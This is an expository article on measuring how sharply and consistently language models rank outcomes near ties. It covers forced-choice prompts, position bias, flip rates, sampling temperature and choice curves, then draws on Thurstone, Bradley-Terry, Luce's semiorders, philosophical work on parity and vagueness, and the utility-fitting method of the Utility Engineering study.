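# Measuring How Sharply and Consistently Language Models Rank Values Near Ties

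## Near ties, flip rates and the sharpness of a choice curve

Preference elicitation infers what a person, an animal or a machine values from the choices it makes. Economists and psychologists have long used it on people, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text by computing how likely each possible next word or word fragment is. Researchers describe two outcomes, ask the model which it prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a ranking that accounts for the answers. When two outcomes are close in value, a model may choose differently when asked again, or when the experimenter swaps their order or rewords the question. Such reversals could come from noise around a definite ranking, from indifference, from a vague or incomplete ranking, or from several rankings at once. To tell these apart, researchers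 start with a few measurements, most of them borrowed from the psychology of perception.

Here, saying that a model "prefers" a car to $1,000 means only that it picks the car when asked, and makes no claim about experience. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing money would feel and to choose between gambles and sure sums. They state that the ratings are not evidence that models feel, and the ratings did not reliably explain the choices better than the sums of money did. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) likewise treats models of choice as descriptions of a language model's output and its consistency.

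### Forced choices and choice probabilities

The basic instrument is the forced choice, a prompt that offers two options and requires the model to pick one. A typical prompt, close to the one that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*, runs:

> Which of these outcomes would you prefer?
> Option A: You get $3,000.
> Option B: You get a car.
> Answer with a single letter, A or B.

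A single answer to this prompt is weak evidence because the same prompt can yield "A" one time and "B" the next. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a character) in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one token according to those probabilities. Researchers want the choice probability, which is the probability that the model picks a given option of the pair.

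Researchers can estimate a choice probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. Mazeika and colleagues sent most of their prompts ten times. This repeated sampling works with any model, but ties are hard to locate with small samples. If the true probability is exactly one half, ten answers will split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. A hundred answers reduce the standard error to 0.05 but take ten times as much compute.

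Researchers can also compute the choice probability from the model's token probabilities in a single query, instead of approximating it by sampling answers repeatedly. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenarios labelled 1 and 2 and asked which was morally worse. They took the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer and divided each by their sum. If a model gives 0.60 to "1" and 0.38 to "2", the choice probability of scenario 1 is 0.60/0.98, or 0.61. The two labels together had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model, so ignoring other tokens discarded little.

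This method is precise, but it limits which models can be tested and how. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which does not expose these probabilities, and they switched reasoning off in the other models because the method captures an answer before any deliberation. When a model reasons in writing first, its choice probability depends on all the arguments it might have written, and only sampling whole answers can estimate it. Wasson and colleagues also concede that they are assuming a first-token probability represents a preference.

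### Why researchers show each pair in both orders

Many models have a position bias, meaning they tend to pick the option shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of its content. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever was listed first. An experimenter who used only one order would have recorded a firm preference for the option listed first.

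The standard remedy is to present the pair in both orders and average the results. If p₁ is the probability of picking the money when it comes first and p₂ is the probability when it comes second, the averaged choice probability is (p₁ + p₂)/2. For GPT-4o on this pair, that is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. A near tie is a pair whose averaged choice probability is close to 0.5.

That definition depends on the model's choices, so an experimenter cannot guarantee a near tie by making two options equal on paper. Marks and Vollberg included trials in which a gamble and a sure sum had the same expected value (average payout). Most of their nine models clearly preferred the sure sum, taking the gamble on only 11% to 38% of those trials.

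### Flip rates

A model that always answers "A" and a model that answers at random both average 0.5 on every pair. To tell them apart, one has to ask again and see whether the choice changes. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose chosen option changes between two askings. Interpreting it requires knowing whether the askings differed only in the random draw or also in the order or the wording.

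Suppose only the random draw changes between repetitions. If the model picks one of two options with probability p, two independent answers disagree when it picks that option first and the other second, or the reverse. Each sequence has probability p(1 − p), so the flip rate on repetition is 2p(1 − p).

Published flip rates do not all follow this definition. Two studies of language models as judges, which pick the better of two written answers, use different measures. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measures the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which 2p(1 − p) predicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures the share of verdicts that differ from the majority, which approaches the smaller of p and 1 − p over many repetitions of a two-way choice.

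| Choice probability p | Two answers disagree, 2p(1 − p), as in Ayyagari | Answers against the majority, as in Yagubyan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For a fairly clear preference, the two definitions differ by almost a factor of two. Yagubyan also randomised the order of the answers from trial to trial, so that figure can mix the effects of a new draw and of answer position. Because the middle column hardly changes between 0.5 and 0.6, repetition flips are poor at telling one near tie from another, though they separate near ties from clear preferences well enough.

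If the order is reversed between the two askings, the choice flips when the model picks the money in one order and the car in the other. The flip rate is then p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model picks the money when it comes first and second. For the model that always answers "A", p₁ is 1 and p₂ is 0, so it never flips when the order stays the same and always flips when the order is reversed. For the model that answers at random, both probabilities are 0.5, so it flips half the time in either case.

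In intermediate cases, the reversal flip rate is easy to misread because it combines position bias with the ordinary chance of a different draw. When p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3, which average to 0.55, repeating the question in a fixed order produces flips 32% of the time with the money first and 42% with the money second, or 37% on average. Reversing the order produces flips 62% of the time. The excess over the average repetition rate is 0.25, which equals (p₁ − p₂)², and simple algebra shows that this formula holds for any p₁ and p₂. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in models that label content safe or unsafe under reworded policies, and favors a flip measure that subtracts the baseline jitter.

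### The choice curve and its slope

Flip rates describe choices between fixed pairs of options. To learn how finely a model discriminates, an experimenter has to change one option by degrees. Suppose the experimenter varies the sum of money offered against the car and plots the probability that the model takes the money. At small sums the curve lies close to zero. It climbs slowly, then steeply as it passes one half, and flattens out close to one. People produce the same S shape when they judge which of two lights is brighter. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) describes the economic counterpart, in which the relative value of two options replaces the strength of a stimulus.

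The usual formula for such a curve is the logistic function, P = 1/(1 + e^(−bx)), where P is the choice probability, x is the improvement beyond the point where the options tie, and b is the slope. Equivalently, the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal bx, so each extra unit of improvement adds b to the log-odds. At a choice probability of 75%, the odds are 3 to 1, so moving from 50% to 75% takes an improvement of ln(3)/b, or about 1.1/b. That is about $2,200 beyond the tie point if b is 0.5 per thousand dollars, and about $220 if b is 5 per thousand dollars.

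Perception researchers call this distance a just-noticeable difference. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) fitted logistic curves to drivers' judgements of which of two accelerations was stronger, and took the gap between the 50% and 75% points as the smallest difference a driver could reliably notice. Repeated choices between two options this far apart still flip 37.5% of the time, and the 90% point is exactly twice as far from the 50% point.

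The slope measures sharpness, which is how quickly the choice probability moves away from one half as one option gets better. Consistency is how well choices agree with one another, across repetitions of a pair or across different pairs. A model that always answers "A" is perfectly repeatable when the options stay in a fixed order, but its answers do not respond to the amount of money. Another model could switch sharply from the car to the money at $4,000 and from a holiday to the money at $2,000, yet choose the holiday over the car. Each of its curves is sharp, but at $3,000 it prefers the car to the money, the money to the holiday, and the holiday to the car. This circle violates transitivity (the requirement that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z). *Incoherent Values?* (2026) makes the opposite point, that a model can show no circles across 21 pairs and still fail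 a test built on graded changes to the options.

The flip rate over a set of pairs depends on what share of them are near ties. If a model picks its preferred option with probability 0.99 on clear pairs and 0.6 on close ones, the repetition flip rate is about 7% when one pair in ten is close and 25% when half are. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and calls the result a stress test, so those flip rates should not carry over to easier comparisons.

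Position bias is also separate from slope. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, two monkeys' choice curves became shallower when the offers came one after the other, and both animals also favoured the second offer. A researcher who pools the two orders can mistake position bias for a shallow slope. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the car over $1,000 and $10,000 over the car in both orders. It switched to the money somewhere between $1,000 and $3,000 when the money was listed first, and somewhere between $3,000 and $10,000 when it was listed second. Each curve could be a sharp step, but their average would still have a plateau at 0.5, which looks like a broad zone of near ties.

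Perception researchers have long disagreed about whether to pool data from the two presentation orders. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, hold that order effects make pooled data uninterpretable, and they analyse each order separately. They would also let observers report being undecided, because forced guesses mix what observers perceive with how they guess. *Does time ever fly or slow down?* shows that when observers favour one position in their guesses, the curves for the two orders can shift by equal amounts in opposite directions from the true point of equality. In that case, the average still puts the tie in the right place but makes the curve look too shallow. Pooling is therefore easier to defend for ranking outcomes than for measuring sharpness. Mazeika and colleagues, who wanted a ranking,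 predicted held-out choices markedly better when they averaged over both orders.

### Sampling temperature

All of these numbers depend on the sampling temperature, a setting in the software that turns a model's score for each token into a probability. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (2024) gives the standard formula for a set of answer letters, which divides each score by the temperature, raises e to the result, and divides that by the total over all the letters. With two options, the log-odds equal the gap between their scores divided by the temperature.

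If the log-odds are 1 at temperature 1, the choice probability is 0.73. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds double and the probability rises to 0.88, while at temperature 2 they halve and it falls to 0.62. For the same model and question, the flip rate on repetition is therefore 39% at temperature 1, 21% at 0.5 and 47% at 2. On the choice curve, a temperature of T divides the slope b by T and multiplies the 50%-to-75% distance by T, giving T × ln(3)/b. Sharpness figures taken at different temperatures are comparable only after correcting for this. Wasson and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1 wherever they relied on a company's interface, so that temperature did not rescale the probabilities they read.

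Relative values are more robust. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the score gap between two answer labels as the difference in value between the options multiplied by an unknown scale. It then estimates a model's risk aversion as a ratio, so the scale cancels. Experiments by Mazeika and colleagues also support this, since the average values they fitted to outcomes correlated above 0.99 across temperature settings in both models they checked.

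At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the choice curve becomes a vertical step. A pair with log-odds of 0.01 then gives the same answer every time, just as a pair with log-odds of 10 does, so repeating the question can't reveal near ties. Reversing the order of the options can still reveal some of them, because a position bias too weak to change a clear preference may be strong enough to change a close one.

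When Ayyagari ran four judges ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero, some verdicts still changed. Rounding differences and the way cloud servers batch requests may be responsible, though the experiment did not isolate a cause. Ayyagari identified the "close-call" items by their changed verdicts, so the high flip rates on those items are not independent evidence that flips indicate near ties in value.

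## What inconsistent choices can mean: noise, indifference, vagueness or several rankings

Even after an experimenter averages over both presentation orders and fixes the temperature, a model still picks each option half the time in some pairs. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have argued since the 1920s about what such a split means, nearly always in people, and much of the argument concerns one kind of example. Let A be a car and B a holiday, and suppose a chooser picks each half the time. Add a $500 fuel card to the car to make A+, which the chooser picks over the plain car 95% of the time. How often will the chooser pick A+ over the holiday?

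Someone who values the car and the holiday exactly equally should choose the car once the fuel card is added, but the card may make no difference to someone who has no way of weighing cars against holidays. The choice between A+ and B therefore looks like a test of what the original even split meant, and both economists and philosophers have used it as one.

### Noise around a definite ranking

People sometimes contradict themselves when they compare the same two things on different occasions. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone concluded from this that the impression a thing makes must fluctuate. A specimen of handwriting, for example, looks slightly better on some occasions than on others. Its place on the scale is the impression it makes most often, but the judge picks whichever specimen looks better at the moment. This is an early random utility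 model, in which each option's value varies randomly from choice to choice and the person chooses the option whose value is higher at that moment. Thurstone's judge has a noisy preference, meaning a fixed ranking that individual choices sometimes depart from by error.

In modern notation, the law gives the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 as

> P(1 over 2) = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

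S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between the impressions. Φ is the share of a normal (bell) curve below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions, which is the noise in the comparison.

Thurstone's simplest version, which he offered for coarse scaling, gives every item the same σ and in effect sets r to zero, so every comparison has the same noise. Ninety-five percent of a normal curve lies below 1.64 standard deviations, so in the car example A+ sits 1.64 units of noise above A. Because A and B split evenly, they have the same scale value, and A+ also sits 1.64 units above B. It should therefore beat the holiday 95% of the time.

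Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative of this model in 1952. It assigns each option a value u and sets

> P(A over B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The Bradley-Terry model is the logistic curve from the previous section, with the difference in value as its input. The odds of picking A over B equal e^(u(A) − u(B)), so odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A+ beats A at odds of 19 to 1 (95%) and A and B are at 1 to 1, then A+ must beat B at 19 to 1. Exact indifference between A and B means that u(A) equals u(B), so on this scale it too predicts a decisive win for A+ over B.

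These predictions depend on every comparison being equally noisy. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives an example of three specimens, A, B and C, whose impressions fluctuate by different amounts. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the two gaps on the scale are unequal. The comparison across the larger gap is also noisier, which offsets the effect of the gap on the percentage.

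### Differences too small to notice

In both formulas, even a tiny difference in value tilts the choice a little. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) allows for differences that the chooser does not notice. In the simplest version, the chooser prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than a fixed threshold δ. If the two values differ by δ or less, the chooser is indifferent, in the loose sense of having no noticeable preference, and a forced choice becomes a guess.

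In the standard example, a coffee drinker who prefers one cube of sugar to five is given 401 cups, with the sugar rising from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and so is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Indifference of this kind is not transitive, because enough differences too small to taste add up to one the drinker can taste.

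In the car example, a threshold can explain why a noticeable improvement fails to break the tie, even if all three options have exact values. Suppose the threshold is 1, and the car is worth 0, the holiday 0.8 and the car with the fuel card 1.5. The car and the holiday are less than 1 apart, so the chooser guesses between them. The card raises the car's value by 1.5, which is enough for the chooser to notice. But the car with the card is only 0.7 better than the holiday, so the chooser still guesses between those two.

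The holiday can be at most one threshold better than the car, or the chooser would have noticed the difference. So if the car improves by more than two thresholds, it must be noticeably better than the holiday.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have used the same three comparisons to argue that some rankings have gaps. Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the more creative. Each seems better in some respects, and neither is obviously better overall. Now imagine a slightly more creative Mozart. He beats the real Mozart, but he does not seem to beat Michelangelo. For the car and the holiday, the argument runs:

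1. The chooser prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. The chooser prefers A+ to A.
3. The chooser does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If the chooser valued A and B exactly equally, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So the chooser does not value A and B equally.

If A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal, the chooser has an incomplete preference. Chang argues instead that A and B can still be comparable, through a fourth relation she calls parity. She imagines a very bad composer, Talentlessi, who is comparable to Michelangelo because he is plainly less creative. Small improvements lead from Talentlessi up to Mozart, and it is hard to believe that any one of them could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so she infers that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Parity and incomparability are hard to tell apart in a forced choice, because under either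 one, the choice between A and B can stay unsettled even after A is slightly improved.

Anyone who accepts Luce's thresholds can grant all five steps and still deny that the ranking has a gap. In the example with values of 0, 0.8 and 1.5, the chooser does not value A and B equally, because the holiday is worth more, but the difference is too small to notice. The lack of a noticeable preference in step 1 therefore does not show that neither option ranks higher. *Small amendment arguments* derives the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this form do reveal an incomplete ranking.

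Improving B as well helps with the threshold problem. Let B+ be the holiday with a restaurant voucher. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes an attitude that is "insensitive to mild sweetening" in both directions. The chooser prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. A single threshold cannot produce this pattern. If the chooser notices both improvements, each is worth more than δ, so together they are worth more than 2δ. If the chooser notices no difference between A+ and B or between B+ and A, then A+ exceeds B by at most δ and B+ exceeds A by at most δ, so these differences total at most 2δ. Both totals equal u(A+) + u(B+) − u(A) − u(B), which cannot be both more than 2δ and at most 2δ. An experimenter who improves only the car could mistake a threshold for a gap in the ranking, but improving each option in turn rules this out.

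### Vagueness and several rankings

Another objection to step 3 is that there may be no definite fact about whether the chooser prefers A+ to B. *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy* (Constantinescu, 2011) contrasts two accounts of such cases. On the standard account, which most philosophers took from Joseph Raz, it is false that the first option is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equal. John Broome holds instead that the comparison is vague, like the question of whether an orange-red patch is red. Applied to preferences, Raz's account describes an incomplete preference and Broome's describes a vague one.

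Broome's argument concerns a series of options that improve in small steps, such as cars ranging from a wreck to a limousine, each compared with the same holiday. The holiday is better than the wreck, and the limousine is better than the holiday. For some cars in between, neither the car nor the holiday is plainly better. The edges of this zone are blurred, since no particular car seems to be the first that is better than the holiday. Broome adds a premise he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that the holiday is better than the car, and not false that the car is better than the holiday, then the car is better.

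Suppose the zone contains truly incomparable pairs, and take a car at its vague upper edge. This car is either incomparable with the holiday or better than it, so it is false that the holiday is better. Because the edge is vague, it is not false that the car is better. By the collapsing principle, the car is then better, which contradicts the assumption that it is a borderline case. Broome concludes that a zone with vague edges contains no truly incomparable pairs and is vague throughout.

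Broome's argument depends on the collapsing principle, which several philosophers reject. *Broome's argument against value incomparability* (2004) claims mainly that the principle is dubious and the argument therefore unconvincing. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, built a formal model of value that allows both vagueness and several types of incommensurability, so accepting one does not mean giving up the other. Luke Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* does not rely on the principle but still defends the view that the puzzling cases are vague. Chang has since agreed that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, which is why she thinks she must argue against vagueness separately.

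We can't predict forced choices from a vague preference without a rule for how the chooser picks. One natural rule is to draw a ranking at random each time from all the complete rankings that would be acceptable ways of making the preference precise, and then follow it. The probability of choosing an option is then the share of these rankings that favour it. All of them put A+ above A, but only some put A+ above B. Under this rule, a vague preference produces the same pattern of choices as several rankings held at once.

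Such a mixture only loosely constrains how often A+ beats the holiday. Suppose half the rankings put the car A above the holiday, and 95% put A+ above A. Replacing A with A+ wins over the rankings that place the holiday above A but below A+. It can lose only rankings that put A above A+, at most 5% of the total. So A+ beats the holiday between 45% and 100% of the time. The figure stays near 50% if few rankings place the holiday between A and A+, and approaches 100% if nearly all the rankings that favoured the holiday over A did so by less than the value of a fuel card.

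An incomplete ranking also doesn't determine what the chooser does when forced to pick between options it leaves unranked. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people whose forced choices between two answers train a language model. They prove that someone who must choose between incomparable answers will look less than fully rational to the system that learns from her, because she may pick at random and so reverse herself later. But she could instead always take the option listed first, or repeat her last choice. An incomplete preference is therefore compatible with an even split that doesn't respond to small improvements, as well as with other patterns.

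### Indifference against indecisiveness

Economists have tried to draw the distinction from choices alone. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) disputed the common belief among economists that the preferences revealed by choices must be complete. They count two options as indifferent only if both compare the same way with every other option. The car and the holiday fail this test if A+ beats the car but not the holiday.

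Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, extended the criterion to choices that vary from one occasion to the next. One of their examples closely resembles the car example. A person chooses x half the time when the alternative is y and half the time when it is z, but always chooses y over z. Indifference cannot explain this if the person's ranking is complete and transitive, because x would have to be equal to both y and z even though y is better than z. They think it much more reasonable that the person cannot decide how x compares with the other two.

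The step from "every time" to 95% matters because Ok and Tserenjigmid's definitions depend only on whether an option has any chance of winning. If the plain car beats A+ even 5% of the time, the formal test treats the two as a possible tie, and choices in which every option has some chance pass the test for indifference automatically. Ok and Tserenjigmid give a second example, in which x beats y 99% of the time, and say that a real preference with occasional mistakes is a more plausible reading than indifference. A language model sampled at a temperature above zero gives almost every answer some probability, so an experimenter using the criterion has to choose a figure, such as 95%, to count as "every time". That choice requires a theory of errors, which the formal test had avoided.

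They also prove a result that limits what their method can show. In an additive random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus some random noise, and the fixed values give a complete ranking, as in Thurstone's theory. Choices from any such model can also be described as those of someone who maximises a possibly incomplete preference and picks at random among the options that no other option beats.

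### How shared noise imitates a gap in the ranking

Because of the correlation term in Thurstone's law, a definite ranking can give the same result as an incomplete one. Thurstone noted that a judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in both specimens. Such shared fluctuations cancel when the judge compares the two. A car and the same car with a fuel card should share nearly all their fluctuations, because whatever makes cars attractive at a given moment makes both attractive, while a car and a holiday share far fewer.

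Suppose A and B have exactly the same scale value and A+ is worth 1 unit more. Let the noise in the comparison have a standard deviation of 0.6 between A+ and A, and of 5 between A+ and B. Then

> P(A+ over A) = Φ(1/0.6) = Φ(1.67) = 95%
> P(A+ over B) = Φ(1/5) = Φ(0.2) = 58%

The ranking is complete and exact, and the car with the fuel card (A+) is better than the holiday by exactly as much as it is better than the car alone (A). But anyone who ran the small-improvement test with a few dozen repetitions would probably report that the fuel card did not break the tie. Ordinary fluctuations in value can produce these standard deviations. If each option's value fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3.54, the difference between two independent options has a standard deviation of 5. If the values of A and A+ have a correlation of 0.986, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.6.

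Thurstone pointed out that the scaling problem cannot be solved if every pair of items may have its own correlation, because each new comparison then adds an unknown as well as an equation. He therefore assumed that the correlation is the same for all pairs. This assumption is harmless when all the items are handwriting samples, but it fails when some pairs are nearly identical and others have little in common, which is the situation the small-improvement test is designed to create.

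He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that allows for this. The choice probability is

> P(A over B) = F( (u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B) )

F is an S-shaped function such as Φ, and d measures how different the two options are. For a given difference in value, a larger d keeps the choice probability closer to one half. Thurstone's law with correlated noise belongs to this family, with the standard deviation of the difference as d. The motivating example is traced to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who described it in 1958, and to a version credited to L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell to the bicycle does not settle the choice, though the child immediately prefers the bicycle with the bell to the one without.

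Models of this family still make one firm prediction about the car. If A and B are each chosen exactly half the time and A+ beats A, then A+ must beat B more than half the time, even if only slightly. This follows from moderate transitivity, one of several probabilistic versions of transitivity.

### What people and frogs do

People show this pattern in experiments with real prizes. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), whose results He and Natenzon report, recorded thousands of choices between simple lotteries by 21 male Caltech undergraduates. For each student, they adjusted a risky lottery and a safer one until he chose them about equally often. When they added a third lottery that was clearly better than the safer one, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the risky one only 78% of the time. A single Bradley-Terry scale predicts 95% for both. When the third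 lottery was clearly worse than the safer one, students chose it over the safer one only 4% of the time, but over the risky one 33% of the time.

The students' choices could reflect incomplete preferences between risk and safety, but the same pattern can also arise because some comparisons are harder than others. Tversky and Russo (1969) asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. A third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it correctly 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape and 67% of the time against the one with a different shape. Area is a definite quantity, so the pattern appeared even though nothing about the true ranking was incomplete or vague.

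Animals without language can also make choices that don't fit a single scale. Lea and Ryan (2015) recorded the choices of female túngara frogs among male mating calls. The frogs chose call B over call A 63% of the time, and call A over call C 84% of the time. If their choices had followed a single Bradley-Terry scale, they would have chosen B over C about 90% of the time, but they did so only 69% of the time.

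Converting the human figures into Thurstone's terms gives a rough idea of how much extra noise would explain them. If the students' tie was exact, the fall from 95% to 78% means that comparisons across types were about twice as noisy as comparisons within a type. The results with the worse lottery imply a ratio of about four, and the rectangles a ratio of a little over two. In the worked example with the car, a fall from 95% to 58% implies a ratio of more than eight. Shared noise on the scale seen in these experiments would weaken the effect of a small improvement but not eliminate it. If the choice probability stayed within a point or two of 50%, explaining it by noise would require an extreme difference in noise, and a gap or a vague zone in the ranking would become a more plausible explanation. This only compares magnitudes, though, and no one knows in advance how noisy a given chooser's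 comparisons should be.

### Observations that would separate the accounts

The most direct next step is to make the improvement larger. The table extends the example to fuel cards of different amounts, assuming that value rises in proportion to the money. The last column describes a chooser whose ranking has a gap, so the car beats the holiday only when the card is worth more than $2,500. Inside the gap, this chooser picks at random.

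| Fuel card added to the car | Same noise for every pair | Definite ranking, shared noise | Incomplete ranking with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 95% | 58% | 50% |
| $1,000 | over 99% | 66% | 50% |
| $2,000 | over 99% | 79% | 50% |
| $4,000 | over 99% | 95% | close to 100% |

Experiments that improve one option step by step use the fact that shared noise makes the choice probability climb from the start, whereas a gap keeps it flat until it rises abruptly. At $500, shared noise predicts 58% and a gap predicts 50%, a difference too small to detect reliably with a hundred answers. Four hundred answers reduce the standard error to 2.5 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish the two fairly reliably. At $2,000, even a modest sample would be enough.

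A vague preference falls between these two columns. Its blurred edges round off the corners of the flat stretch, which disappears if the acceptable rankings are spread widely enough. In the extreme case, the share of rankings that favour the car follows the same bell curve as Thurstone's noise, and the two predictions are identical at every step. No set of choices between these options could then distinguish a single noisy ranking from several rankings, but evidence about causes still could. If the model uses one ranking after discussing family budgets and another after discussing leisure, fixing the context should make its choices sharp, whereas random error should remain in any context.

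An experimenter can also vary the size of the stakes. Zhang derives the S-shaped choice curve from the effort needed to tell nearby values apart. In that theory, larger payoffs justify more effort, so the curve becomes steeper around the tie. Preferences that are noisy for this reason should therefore sharpen as the stakes rise. Higher stakes would not close a gap in the ranking, because closer attention would find no ranking there.

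An experimenter can also ask about A against B and A+ against B on the same occasion. Under the shared-noise numbers above, a single momentary draw decides both answers, so they should agree about 92% of the time. Two independent random picks would agree half the time. But people and language models may both keep their second answer consistent with their first, which would produce agreement under any of the accounts.

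Finally, the experimenter can distinguish indifference from incompleteness by letting the chooser postpone the decision for a small fee. Someone who values two options exactly equally has no reason to pay for a delay, but someone who cannot rank them may prefer to wait. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment based on this principle. In both of its treatments, people could select several options from a menu to express a tie. One treatment required them to choose something, while the other let them avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Each person made 50 decisions. Either ordinary utility maximisation or one of two models of incomplete preference explained the choices of only about 55% of the participants well.

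Paying to defer a choice is good evidence against indifference, but it does not establish a gap in the ranking. Someone who has a definite ranking but sees the options unclearly also has a reason to pay for a second look. People also defer for other reasons, such as disliking every option. An experimenter can check for dislike by including pairs in which one option is plainly better, since someone who dislikes both options would still defer. Observing choices after the delay would help distinguish a gap from an unclear view. With more time or information, a chooser with a hidden ranking should begin to choose in line with it, while a chooser with no ranking should be no closer to a decision.

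## Repeated forced choices fitted to a single utility scale

To test whether a model's choices reflect a wider ranking, researchers ask it to choose between pairs drawn from hundreds of unrelated outcomes and check whether a single scale of value accounts for the answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 language models and concluded that more capable models choose increasingly like an agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number and ranks higher numbers above lower ones. Their measures show that the choices are highly ordered overall, but reveal much less about close pairs.

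### Selecting and sampling the pairs

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from trivial to catastrophic. For example, the model receives a kayak, the model receives $10, the Federal Reserve raises interest rates by 2%, or an asteroid devastates the Earth. In each prompt, the model reads two of these as observations about the world and has to say which implied state of the world it would prefer.

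Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly, so Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965 of them, or about 7%. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted a provisional scale. They then added pairs in batches of 500, refitting the scale after each batch. For each batch, they sought pairs whose provisional values were among the closest 10% and whose outcomes had so far appeared in few comparisons. If too few pairs qualified, they loosened these limits and filled the rest of the batch with random pairs. Each outcome ended up in about 36 pairs on average. With ten answers in each order, the procedure requires roughly 180,000 answers per model.

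Concentrating on close pairs is efficient, because comparing $10 with an asteroid impact, for example, reveals little about the value of $10. It also means that the pairs used to fit the scale include more near ties than a random sample would, while the pairs used to test it were chosen at random.

### A mean and a variance for every outcome

The fitted scale is a version of Thurstone's law with the correlation r set to zero. Each outcome x has its own mean value μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), and the probability of picking x over y is

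> P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

For 500 outcomes, the computer adjusts 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones. The units are arbitrary, since doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predictions unchanged.

The means give the ranking. The variances come from how quickly an outcome's choice probabilities change from one alternative to the next. Suppose that receiving a kayak and learning that Japan has granted citizenship to some AIs have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 0.6 for the kayak and 1.5 for the news. If each is compared with alternatives that have a standard deviation of 0.8, the noise in the comparison is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0 for the kayak and √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 1.7 for the news.

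| Rival's mean, relative to the outcome | Kayak wins | Citizenship news wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit lower | 84% | 72% |
| 2 units lower | 98% | 88% |

At an exact tie, the variance does not affect the prediction, so the fit estimates an outcome's variance entirely from pairs that are near a tie but not exactly tied.

### What a large variance can mean

A large fitted variance indicates that choices involving an outcome shift only gradually as the alternatives get better or worse. Either a vague preference or noise around a definite ranking could produce this pattern, and the formula has no term that would separate the two.

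Other causes can also inflate the variance. Position bias flattens the averaged choice curve around a tie, although Mazeika and colleagues interpret the bias as a way of expressing indifference. Ambiguous descriptions could have a similar effect. Mazeika and colleagues note that the prompts don't specify the background state of the world, so a model that assumes cancer already has a cure may put little value on news of one. They raise this as a problem for comparing models, but a single model could also assume different backgrounds on different occasions. Finally, an outcome that is chosen over some high-ranked outcomes but rejected in favor of some low-ranked ones will tend to receive a large variance, because this makes those choices less improbable under the fitted model. In that case, the variance is large because a single scale describes the outcome poorly.

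The bell-curve shape also cannot represent the flat stretch and sudden jump that a gap in the ranking can produce. The fit would smooth them into one gentle slope, and the gap would appear as a large variance.

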